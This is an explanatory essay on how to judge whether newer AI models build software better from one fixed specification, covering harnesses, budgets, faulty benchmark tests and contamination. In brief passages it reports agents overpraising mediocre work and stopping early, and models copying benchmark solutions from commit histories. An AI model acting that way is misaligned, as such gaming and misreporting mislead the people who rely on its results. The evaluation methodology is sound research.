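# How much newer AI models improve at building software from a fixed specification: the evidence and how to judge it

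## What it means to compare AI models on one specification

Much of the informal evidence that AI models are getting better at programming comes from developers who give the same written product description to successive models, usually from the same company, and compare how much work each build leaves for a person. A developer might report that the build from last year's model needed days of fixing and the build from this year's model needed about an hour.

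Companies and individuals both compare models this way. Base44, a service that builds apps from text prompts, tests each new model in Anthropic's Claude series on several types of app and records latency, cost and build errors. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the team found that Claude Fable 5 built more complete apps from the first prompt, including edge cases that earlier models had skipped. This is a customer story on the seller's own website, so it is more useful as an example than as evidence. *Using a spec as a benchmark*, a post on a personal blog, reports 22 runs of one specification for a collaborative retrospective board across different models, agents and configurations. Research groups compare models on dozens of specifications at once, and successive Claude models have tried to build the same C compiler.

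In the typical claim, the developer observed that one repair job took less time than another. Attributing the difference to the newer model is an inference, and so is expecting that model to do equally well on other software. People who repeat such a story as evidence of capability growth usually mean the observation and both inferences.

Comparing models on one specification is persuasive because the output is a product that somebody can open and use, and the result is measured in hours of work, which is what a team deciding whether to switch models wants to know. The unchanged specification also looks like an experimental control. Building a whole product may also be where progress is most visible. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where incremental improvement had crossed "an invisible capability line" and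 much harder coding problems suddenly became feasible. If he is right, the ratio between two models' hours is a poor measure of how much better the newer one is. An application with a broken login is useless however good the rest of it is, so a fairly small improvement in the model could reduce days of repair to an hour.

### An invented example and the basic terms

The following example, including any figures given for it, is invented to show how the terms differ. Suppose a company wants a web application for booking its meeting rooms. Users log in, see a list of rooms, and make bookings. The application refuses any booking that conflicts with an existing one, frees the room when a booking is cancelled, and produces a monthly report of the hours booked for each room. Thirty acceptance tests check whether the application does all this.

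The *specification* is the written or executable description of what the software must do, and every model receives it unchanged. In the example, it is a short document with sentences such as "the application must refuse a booking that overlaps another booking of the same room". Real specifications range from a single sentence to many thousands of words.

An *end-to-end implementation* is a complete, running program built from the specification alone, starting from an empty workspace, with no person writing code. The folder holds only the room-booking document at the start and a working application at the end. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in much the same way, as going from a requirement in ordinary language to a complete and executable code repository.

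A language model by itself only produces text. A *coding agent* is a language model that can also read and write files, run commands and react to the results. It might write the booking form, start the server, see an error message and edit the file that caused it. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Claude Code, for instance, is a harness that calls a Claude model. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), the harness handles the standing instructions, the list of tools, and the choice of which earlier messages and results the model sees again at each step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

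An *acceptance test* checks whether the finished software has one required behaviour. One of the thirty might book Room A from 10:00 to 11:00, try to book it again from 10:30 to 11:30, and pass only if the application refuses the second booking. A *hidden test* is one the agent cannot see while working. For example, the agent can read the rule about overlaps in the specification, but the tester runs the overlap check only after delivery. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps its tests hidden by copying the submitted workspace into a fresh, offline container before adding them.

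*Human correction* is all the work a person does after the agent's first delivery to make the software acceptable, including review, follow-up prompts and manual edits. For example, the developer might notice that a cancelled booking still blocks the room, tell the agent, and then fix a column heading by hand. Work on new requirements should be recorded separately. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that adds or clarifies a requirement from feedback that reports a failure to meet one already stated. If the developer asks halfway through for bookings that repeat every week, the time this takes doesn't reflect a defect in the first build, and counting it as repair would overstate the amount of correction.

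Finally, *pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt meets the stated pass criterion. If the criterion is all thirty tests and four of ten independent builds by the same model meet it, the estimate of pass@1 is 40%. For a benchmark with many tasks the same term usually means the share of tasks that the agent solves on its first try. Anthropic sets two related measures beside it: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. With a single-attempt probability p and independent attempts,

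pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, but succeed in all three only 6% of the time. A developer who has the new model build the application three times and describes the best result is therefore reporting roughly pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts. If the old model had only one attempt, the comparison favours the new model even if the two are equally capable.

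### How building from nothing differs from fixing a bug

Many well-known tests of coding agents involve repairing existing code. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the agent receives a problem report from a real Python project and must change the code so that the failing tests pass and the rest keep passing. This can be hard, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the architecture, dependencies, packaging and build system all exist before the agent starts.

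In the room-booking case the agent has to choose all of that, and even a small choice affects other parts of the application. When a user cancels, the application can delete the booking or keep it and mark it as cancelled. Either is fine, but if the agent keeps the record, the conflict check has to ignore cancelled bookings, the monthly report has to leave them out of its totals, and the page that lists a user's bookings has to show them differently. The agent may write the cancellation code and these three other pieces an hour apart, in four files, with nothing in the initially empty workspace to remind it of the decision.

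Much of the difficulty seems to lie in this sort of consistency. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web services from scratch, attributes about half of the failures to inconsistency between files, a quarter to incoherent architecture and nearly a quarter to dependency handling. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents build Python libraries from one requirements document, records many failures where the code was logically correct but the package lacked a file or one module could not find another. A person who reads the code one function at a time may miss such faults.

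The agent also has to decide when to stop. A bug fix is usually finished when the failing test passes and nothing else has broken, but an agent that builds from a specification with hidden tests has only the specification to check its work against. *NL2Repo-Bench* distinguishes agents that declare the work finished too early from agents that never declare it finished, because they halt to ask a user for confirmation or run out of time. In *Zero2Repo*, the agent has to write a marker file to submit its work, and a good program without the marker scores zero.

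Early stopping is related to how agents judge their own work. An engineer at Anthropic who spent months on long-running builds found that agents tended to praise their output confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, and that some models began to wrap up as they approached what they took to be the limit of their memory. Zeng and colleagues found that missed requirements and inadequate self-checking were the main cause of failure, ahead of incorrect code. Some of these observations come from 2025 models and may be out of date. The engineer reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early but Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not. Still, the observations explain why a model's record on bug fixes is a poor guide here, since a model could get much better at finding faulty lines and still leave out a required feature such as the monthly report.

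### What determines the result

At least six factors affect how well the room-booking application works on delivery and how long a person then spends on it: the model, the harness, the specification, the budget, the person and chance. The developer in the typical claim deliberately changed the model, but a year passed between the two builds, and most of the other factors probably changed too.

A comparison can also depend on how each model was run and what it was trained on. The same model can often run at several levels of reasoning effort, so a tester who uses each model's default may be comparing one at low effort with another at high effort. A later model's training data may also include the task or very similar code.

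The harness is the easiest factor to overlook because it updates itself. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the five harnesses they studied each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and they show one installing a new version without any action by the user. They also found that users who notice a change in quality tend to blame the model. In their own experiment, they reversed the usual comparison by running one model in 35 successive releases of a single harness. Yang and colleagues, who ran several models in two harnesses each, conclude that identifying a result requires naming the harness as well as the model.

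An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request for a video game maker twice, once in a simple harness and once in an elaborate one with separate agents for planning, building and checking. In the game from the simple harness, nothing responded to the player's input, while the other game was playable. But the two runs also differed in specification and budget, since the planning agent expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features and the elaborate run cost over twenty times as much. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer sensibly simplified the harness to suit it, so comparing the builds from before and after can't isolate what the new model contributed.

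Even an unchanged specification can add noise to a comparison if it is ambiguous. For example, it may not say whether a booking that ends at 11:00 conflicts with one that starts at 11:00. If a test depends on the answer, one build can pass and another fail by chance. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas about edge cases. More often, I suspect, the specification changes, because a developer who has spent days repairing the first build will be tempted to add the sentences that would have prevented the problems.

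The budget is the limit on the agent's time, money, or number of steps. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) allows every model five hours per web application, while Yang and colleagues allow two hours per repository. *NL2Repo-Bench* set no limit on steps in its main runs, but when it did impose one, scores rose steadily as the cap increased from 50 to 200 rounds. A developer who tries a newer model on a larger subscription than last year's has therefore changed the budget as well as the model. Even under the same time limit, a faster model gets through more attempts.

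The person using the model affects the result by writing the prompts and deciding what counts as acceptable. In the typical claim, one developer does both repairs, and by the second already knows where a booking application tends to break and how to describe the fault. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the person with a fixed feedback generator and allowing at most two corrective revisions per stage. This makes the runs comparable but leaves out how a real user would have reacted.

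Even when everything else is equal, results vary by chance, because a model that repeats a task seldom writes the same program twice. Tran and colleagues had three models build six applications five times each from unchanged prompts. Most of the variation they measured came from differences between the builds, and less came from the scoring. Yang and colleagues ran each task once per configuration and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a harness from this variation.

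A comparison isolates the model only if the tester holds the other factors constant or averages them out. The tester can fix the harness version, the specification text, the budget and the rules for correction, but has to repeat the build with each model to average out luck. To support a claim about software in general, the tester also has to use specifications besides the room-booking one.

Testing every model in the same harness can still mislead. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's retelling of an Anthropic engineer's experience, describes a newer model that habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness, and much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared once the engineer fixed the defect. A single harness may also favor one model, since some developers reportedly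 train their models for use with a particular harness. A tester can instead give each model the harness that suits it best. This is a reasonable comparison, but it measures whether this year's tools as a whole leave less to fix than last year's. A developer's report of needing an hour instead of days is usually much better evidence for that than for a claim about the model alone.

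## Writing the specification and the tests that decide whether it is met

Before running any model, the tester has to write down what the room-booking application must do and how the thirty tests will check it. Errors in either document affect the scores, and they look like the model's errors to anyone who sees only the scores.

### Four kinds of specification

A one-page product description in ordinary language gives the purpose and the main features, such as "Staff can book meeting rooms, cancel bookings and see how much each room is used." It leaves nearly every detail open, including who may cancel whose booking and which hours the usage report counts. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reconstructed full requirements documents for 341 games, small apps and websites, then reduced each to a brief statement of what the user wants. The statements averaged 13 tokens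 (words or parts of words), while the full documents averaged 193 requirements.

A requirements document with an interface contract lists the required behaviours and specifies how a test will reach them, such as the address of each page or the format of each input and output. It leaves open the internal design and any behaviour the author forgot to list. Without the contract, a test written in advance may be unable to run on a correct build. Zeng and colleagues gave agents requirements documents without a contract, then had another agent adapt the original project's tests to each build. This gives the coding agent more freedom, but the tests are no longer exactly the same for every build.

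When a detailed specification is written together with hidden tests, each test should correspond to a rule in the text. Tran and colleagues, for instance, pair 100 descriptions of web applications with checks that an automated browser agent performs on the running site. Neither the specification nor the tests cover cases the author never thought of. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how much developers leave to a model's guesswork, notes that if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, the tests pass and the program is still broken. The essay recommends property-based tests, which check a general rule on thousands of random inputs. For the room-booking application, such a test could make random bookings and cancellations and check that no room ever has two active bookings at once. A complete formal specification would go further, but the essay argues that for a real application,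 it is often harder to write than the application.

Finally, an existing program can serve as the specification, with the agent required to reproduce its behaviour. ProgramBench gives agents a program they can run and its documentation. With a booking program, for example, the agent can run the original to check whether one booking may start at the minute another ends. However, the agent still has to identify which cases to check, and the original's bugs become requirements unless the tester excludes them. This method also can't specify a product that nobody has built yet.

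A developer who gives two models the one-page description is testing both how well each model guesses what the developer wants and how well it builds software. The developer may want to test both, but if the newer model does better, the result doesn't show which ability improved.

### Why a gap in the specification looks like a failure of the model

When a build lacks something the reviewer expected, the reviewer can't tell from the build whether the agent ignored the specification or the specification left it out. Such gaps in the specification can lower scores greatly. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and gave them to two models under three conditions. With only the client's incomplete request, GPT-5.6 Luna passed every test on 6% of the jobs and GLM-5.3 Flash on 5%. When the agents could question a simulated client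 before coding, the figures rose to 49% and 39%. With the complete requirements from the start, they were 75% and 71%.

The lowest scores probably exaggerate how bad the software was, because an agent that never learned how the tests would start its program could fail even if its code was good. But changing only the information each model received moved its score by more than 65 points. Scores differed much less among nine models that could all ask questions, ranging from 39% to 67%. GPT-5.6 Luna with complete requirements even outscored GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, when Astra had to question the client. So a developer who improves the specification between two builds could easily see a bigger gain than a new model would bring, and wrongly credit the model.

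The same thing can happen on a small scale in the room-booking application. Suppose the company charges each department for the hours in the monthly report, and the only rules about cancellation are "users can cancel a booking" and "cancelling frees the room". Neither rule covers refunds or bookings that are already over. The agent adds a cancel button that works on every booking, including past ones. When a user cancels last Tuesday's booking, its hours disappear from the report and the department pays nothing for a room it used.

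The specification omits two rules: past bookings cannot be cancelled, and late cancellations are charged at half price. The build meets the specification, but the reviewer notes that cancellation is broken and spends forty minutes getting the agent to add the rules. Including them in the specification would save those forty minutes with the next model, whatever its ability.

### Logging defects, clarifications and changes of mind

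Before logging a correction, the reviewer should look for the sentence in the original specification that the build violates. If there is one, the correction is a defect. If the specification includes the feature but doesn't settle the disputed detail, the correction is a clarification, even if the answer seems obvious to the reviewer. If the reviewer wants a feature that the text never mentions, or wants the opposite of what it requires, the correction is a change of mind. The invented example gives cases of each:

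| Reviewer's complaint | Relevant text in the original specification | Log as |
|---|---|---|
| A cancelled booking still blocks the room | "Cancelling frees the room" | Defect |
| Users can cancel a meeting that is already over | "Users can cancel a booking", with no time limit | Clarification |
| Late cancellations should cost half the usual charge | Nothing about charges | Change of mind |
| The report should group hours by department | A report of hours booked for each room | Change of mind |

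The reviewer should log the time spent on every correction, since somebody has to do that work, but only the time spent on defects measures how far the model fell short of the specification. When a sentence in the specification has more than one plausible reading, someone who hasn't seen the build can judge whether the agent's reading was reasonable. If it was, the correction counts as a clarification rather than a defect.

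One objection is that this rule excuses faults any competent developer would avoid, such as storing passwords as plain text. The best remedy is to include a short list of general expectations in the specification before the first run, such as that bookings must survive a restart and bad input must not crash the application. Breaking one of these then counts as a defect. Adding a clarification later creates a new version of the specification, and a fair comparison requires running the older model on that version too.

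### ICAE-Bench: letting the agent ask

The tester could instead keep the request vague and let the agent ask about whatever is missing. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well this works. It started from 480 open-source projects, 40 in each of 12 programming languages, all of which passed their original tests. For each project, Peng and colleagues produced a detailed requirements document, averaging 6,764 tokens, and a set of tests that give the program an input and compare its output with the original's. Some of these tests came from the project, and a model wrote others to cover boundary cases. They then reduced the document to a vague request averaging 276 tokens and stored the omitted details separately.

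The agent reads the vague request and can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, which is another language model. The simulated user can reveal only the stored details, at most three per reply, and gives a standard reply to any question that matches none of them. This stops it from inventing requirements, so the requirements stay the same whatever the agent asks. It is also instructed to act as a strict technical lead who volunteers nothing. A real client would often be more forthcoming, which might raise the scores.

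Six models attempted all 480 projects in Claude Code. Peng and colleagues used a subset of 50 small projects for most of their further experiments.

| Model | Tests passed, 480 projects | Omitted details recovered, 480 projects | Tests passed, 50 small projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 69.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 73.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 56.3% | 36.6% |
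| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 63.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 57.7% | 40.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8% | 44.3% | 2.8% |

These are shares of individual tests. Complete builds were very rare, between 1 and 13 of the 480 depending on the model.

On the 50 small projects, Peng and colleagues also gave the agents the complete document at the start. They chart those scores without listing the figures, but report that the complete document gave the best result for four of the six models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. The comparison may favour Claude Opus 4.8 slightly, because Peng and colleagues had used that model to find and fix faults in the complete documents.

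Peng and colleagues also tried adding all the stored answers to the vague request before the agent began, so that it had nothing left to ask. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 still did worse than with the complete document, so a failure to ask about missing details can't fully explain the gap. The models apparently had trouble turning separate answers into one consistent design.

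Allowing more questions helped only up to a point. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests when allowed 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, although it recovered more of the omitted details as the limit rose. Runnable examples helped much more. When Peng and colleagues put files of sample inputs and expected outputs in the workspace, GLM-5.1's score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it could have obtained the same examples by asking and it recovered slightly fewer of the omitted details than before. This result covers only one model on 50 projects, but it is a good reason to include a few runnable examples in any specification and keep the other tests hidden.

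Among the stronger models, most failures were wrong outputs from software that ran. The software gave a wrong output on at least one test in 443 of GPT-5.5's 480 builds and 387 of Claude Opus 4.8's. MiniMax-M2.5 often failed earlier, and 189 of its builds lacked the script that starts the tests.

Li and colleagues separated misunderstanding from poor coding by making two copies of the session after the agent finished questioning the client. One copy built the software, and the other answered questions about what the client wanted, so the questions couldn't give the builder hints. Across the nine models, the software passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent explained correctly, but only 34% to 68% of those it got wrong. In the room-booking case, a tester could ask a copy of the agent whether users may cancel past bookings, then compare the answer with what the software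 allows.

How well clarification works also depends on who answers the questions. Chen and colleagues had six models question simulated users, based on real conversations between developers and coding agents, and write a requirements document from the answers. They scored each true requirement 1 if the document covered it, 0 if it omitted it and −1 if it contradicted it, then averaged the scores. The mean across models was 0.61 with a precise expert, but 0.43 with a vague user and 0.44 with one who changed their mind.

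The main drawback of allowing questions when comparing successive models is that each model ends up with a different specification. If one agent asks about past bookings and another doesn't, they are no longer building from the same text. To test how well models implement a fixed specification, a tester should therefore provide the complete document and measure questioning separately.

### How acceptance tests go wrong

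A test can be wrong even when the specification is complete. It may require a detail that the specification doesn't mention. Suppose the application must refuse overlapping bookings, and the test checks for the words "Room unavailable". A build that refuses the booking with the message "This room is already booked" fails, although it is correct. A test may also reject a correct build because of a simple mistake, such as expecting a total of 11 hours for bookings that add up to 10.

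Tests can also be too weak and accept a feature that doesn't work. If the test of the monthly report checks only that a number appears beside each room, a build that always prints 12 will pass. Weak tests can hide an improvement between two models because both pass, just as unfair tests can because both fail.

Two OpenAI audits in 2026 found such faults in widely used benchmarks, both of which involve changing existing code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It found material faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functions the description didn't mention.

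One narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a valid solution that uses any other name fails. One wide test comes from a code change that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the description given to the model covers only one of them, so a model can fix that issue correctly and still fail. A model that can reproduce the original change from its training data has an unfair advantage on both tests.

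The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Models are likely to fail faulty problems, so this sample probably contains a higher share of them than the rest of the benchmark. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. OpenAI reports that the best scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and part of this apparent slowdown could come from problems that no model can fairly solve.

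OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

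Besides narrow tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts, the SWE-bench Pro audit found tests that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the investigator agents chose it in 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the roughly 30% of tasks that were broken, either because the tests were weak or because the models guessed the missing details or already knew the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

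Neither percentage is a good estimate for software built from scratch. An agent that changes existing code can often resolve an ambiguity by reading nearby code, which an empty workspace doesn't have. On the other hand, many of the faults arose because the benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one change. Tests written for a new specification can operate the application as a user would, without depending on the name of an internal function.

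### Checks to make before any model runs

The first requirement is a reference solution that passes all thirty tests. Somebody has to build the room-booking application, or finish and carefully inspect a generated one, to show that the tests can run and that no two of them conflict. This is weak evidence that the tests are fair, since the original code change passes the `get_annotation` test because it contains a function with that name. Li and colleagues therefore also required a second correct implementation of every task, written differently, to pass. In the room-booking example, one version could delete cancelled bookings and the other could keep them. A test that accepts only one version is checking a design choice that the specification leaves open.

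Deliberately wrong solutions must fail the tests. To check this, the tester can copy the reference solution several times and break one behaviour in each copy. One copy might leave the room blocked after a cancellation, another might count cancelled hours in the report, and a third might print the same report every month. Each fault should make at least one test fail. Li and colleagues did this for one requirement in each task, although their tasks have about five requirements on average. With thirty tests, the tester can feasibly make a broken version for each one. The tester should also run the tests on the empty workspace, where none should pass.

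Finally, a second person needs to derive each test's expected result from the specification alone. The tester describes the situation, such as a booking from 10:00 to 11:00 followed by a request for the same room from 11:00 to 12:00, but withholds the expected result. The second person writes down what the application should do and marks the sentence in the specification that requires it. If no sentence does, or if the answer differs from the test's, the tester needs to amend the specification or drop the test. Someone who helped write the specification can't do this well, because they will fill gaps in the text from memory without noticing.

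These checks will miss some faults, which will be found only when a model produces an unexpected build. The tester should keep every build so that, after correcting a faulty test, they can rescore all of them, including those from the older model.

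## Holding the tools, budget and prior exposure constant

Even when the specification and the thirty tests are fixed, a newer model can look better than it is because it runs in a different harness, has a larger budget or was previously exposed to the task.

### How much the harness changes the score

Most results on Vibe Code Bench come from a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness. However, Tran and colleagues also ran four of the models in commercial harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and one from the company Factory. Their results as of 7 October 2026 are:

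| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenHands | 67.42% | $10.69 | 86 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 48.47% | $7.51 | 18 min |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 69.85% | $16.66 | 32 min |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 67.39% | $5.93 | 20 min |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 58.19% | $3.63 | 12 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 82.72% | $26.88 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 77.48% | $6.86 | 19 min |
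| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 55.77% | $7.35 | 50 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 51.48% | $5.91 | 26 min |

GPT-5.4 scored 19 points higher in OpenHands than in Codex. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added only 2.4 points in OpenHands, but 9.7 in Codex. A developer who switched harnesses while upgrading could have seen a gain of 21.4 points (from Codex to OpenHands) or a loss of 9.2 (from OpenHands to Codex), and attributed either change to the new model. But the harness doesn't always matter more than the release. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 11.7 points, more than twice the gap between Opus 4.8's scores in the two harnesses.

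These gaps don't isolate the effect of the harness. GPT-5.4's result in OpenHands is labelled "xhigh", a high level of reasoning effort, while its result in Codex has no such label, so some of the 19-point gap may come from a difference in effort. Tran and colleagues also report standard errors of 4 to 5 points for the leading models, so a gap of that size between harnesses could easily be due to chance, although a 19-point gap probably isn't.

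For all four models, the runs with the higher score also cost more and took longer. GPT-5.5 in Codex stopped after an average of 12 minutes, although the benchmark allows five hours. Part of a harness's apparent advantage may therefore come from the model working for longer. Tran and colleagues also refined their instructions for OpenHands through repeated trials. These instructions include testing the deployment before submitting, which would lengthen a run and catch broken builds.

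Studies of bug fixing usually find smaller differences. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run, while switching model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

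Some models were exceptions. On the larger set of 447 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when its response reaches the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

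*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern with three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found no significant difference between those two products and METR's default harnesses for the models tested.

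Two other benchmarks show larger effects from changing the harness. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether agents respect constraints while working on existing code, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 58.5% in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline. Among the models tested in both harnesses, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest in OpenCode and the newer GPT-5.4 scored highest in Cline, although *ANCHOR* doesn't establish that the differences are statistically significant. On Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard for reproducing the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own harness, especially after the organisers corrected some grading errors.

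The harness may matter more when an agent builds something from scratch. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, and each model's overall pass rate varied by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses. But on the eight tasks that required a fresh implementation, OpenHands passed about 11 of 16 attempts (69%), while the other two harnesses each passed about 6 of 16 (38%). These are far too few attempts to settle the matter, but they give testers a reason to be wary of relying on the bug-fixing results.

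Updating a harness seems to matter less than switching to a different one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant improvement in bug fixing across the 35 successive releases they tested with one model, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, the number of hard tasks it passed changed by at most one.

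### Budget and reasoning effort

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Higher effort normally uses more of the budget, which can be a limit on tokens, money, time or steps.

The same effort setting doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. When Tran and colleagues varied the setting on 20 applications, the GPT model and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at higher effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. They explain that the setting is only a suggestion for Opus, which can adjust its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses, though that rise amounts to only one or two of the 45 tasks.

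A tester can make the budget fair in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| What is equal | Question answered | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which model builds more with the same amount of text? | Tokens from different models differ in price and speed |
| Money | Which model builds the better application for the same bill? | The answer can change whenever prices do |
| Time | Which model builds the better application by a deadline? | The answer depends on the speed of the provider's servers |
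| Each model at its best setting | How good an application can each model build? | The newer model may simply use more |

Suppose the older model passes 22 of the room-booking application's tests for $5 and the newer one passes 28 for $50. With both models at their best settings, the newer one is clearly ahead. But for the same $50, the developer could have the older model build the application ten times and keep the best version, or have it correct its first attempt. Cost differences this large occur in practice. On Vibe Code Bench, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score about 90%, but an application costs about $6 with Haiku and $58 with Opus.

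The same limit can affect some models and not others. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the limit. Of those, 65 passed anyway because the code was already good enough when time ran out. More time might not have helped the other 13. In the comparison of three harnesses, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and harness, so agents that failed typically kept working without success.

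Benchmarks sometimes raise their limits as models improve. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit on *SWE Atlas*, its set of leaderboards for coding agents, from 250 to 500 for newer models, to give them more room to explore. This is reasonable for measuring what those models can do, but some of their lead over models tested with 250 steps may come from the extra steps. A fair comparison requires rerunning the older models under the new limit. When Epoch AI changed the harness, environments and token limits of its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation in February 2026, it gave the new setup its own version number and retested key models.

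For a developer deciding which model to use, it is usually best to compare models given equal money or equal time. Running each model at its best setting makes more sense when the claim is about what models have become capable of, provided the tester reports the cost and time beside the score.

### When the newer model has seen the task before

*Contamination* is the presence of the task, its solution or very similar code in a model's training data. A specification can enter the training data if its author posts it online, perhaps with the tests, or if somebody publishes a program built from it. Tran and colleagues hold out 50 specifications for testing, but they have published the applications built by the models in their paper, with records of the building process. If a later model is trained on these, its training data could include a good deal of information about the held-out specifications.

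Contamination of this kind favours newer models because a model can train only on material that existed when its developer collected the data. If the developer of the room-booking application published the repaired code last November, this year's model may have trained on it, but last year's model can't have. When the specification is an old open-source program, both models may have trained on the code, so contamination is less certain to favour the newer one.

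Evidence of contamination is strong for popular bug-fixing benchmarks. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts gave models a task's identifier and a few details from the bug report, then added more in rounds. The models couldn't see the code, the fix or the tests. For each model, the experts found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on more than 18% the model could recall material from the fix or the tests.

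The 18% is more convincing than the 65%, since a model familiar with a project can guess some details of a bug it has never seen. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark. Only the difference between such figures is evidence that the models memorized the benchmark itself.

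A tester can reduce the risk by keeping the task private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* compared 100 new expert-written tasks, 76 of which remain private, with 93 public benchmark datasets to look for close matches. These steps make it unlikely that a model has memorised a solution, but they don't rule out training on similar code, because public benchmarks are only a small part of what models train on. Room-booking applications are common enough that both models have almost certainly trained on some. A private task can also leak during testing if the provider trains on the sessions.

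Changing a task can reveal whether a model relies on memory. The tester might change the room-booking specification to require a ten-minute gap after every meeting, then see whether the newer model still builds the rest correctly. Rewording the specification without changing the rules is a weaker test, because a remembered program would still pass. The new rule may make the task harder, so both models need to attempt both versions. If only the newer model does much worse on the changed version, memory is a likely explanation.

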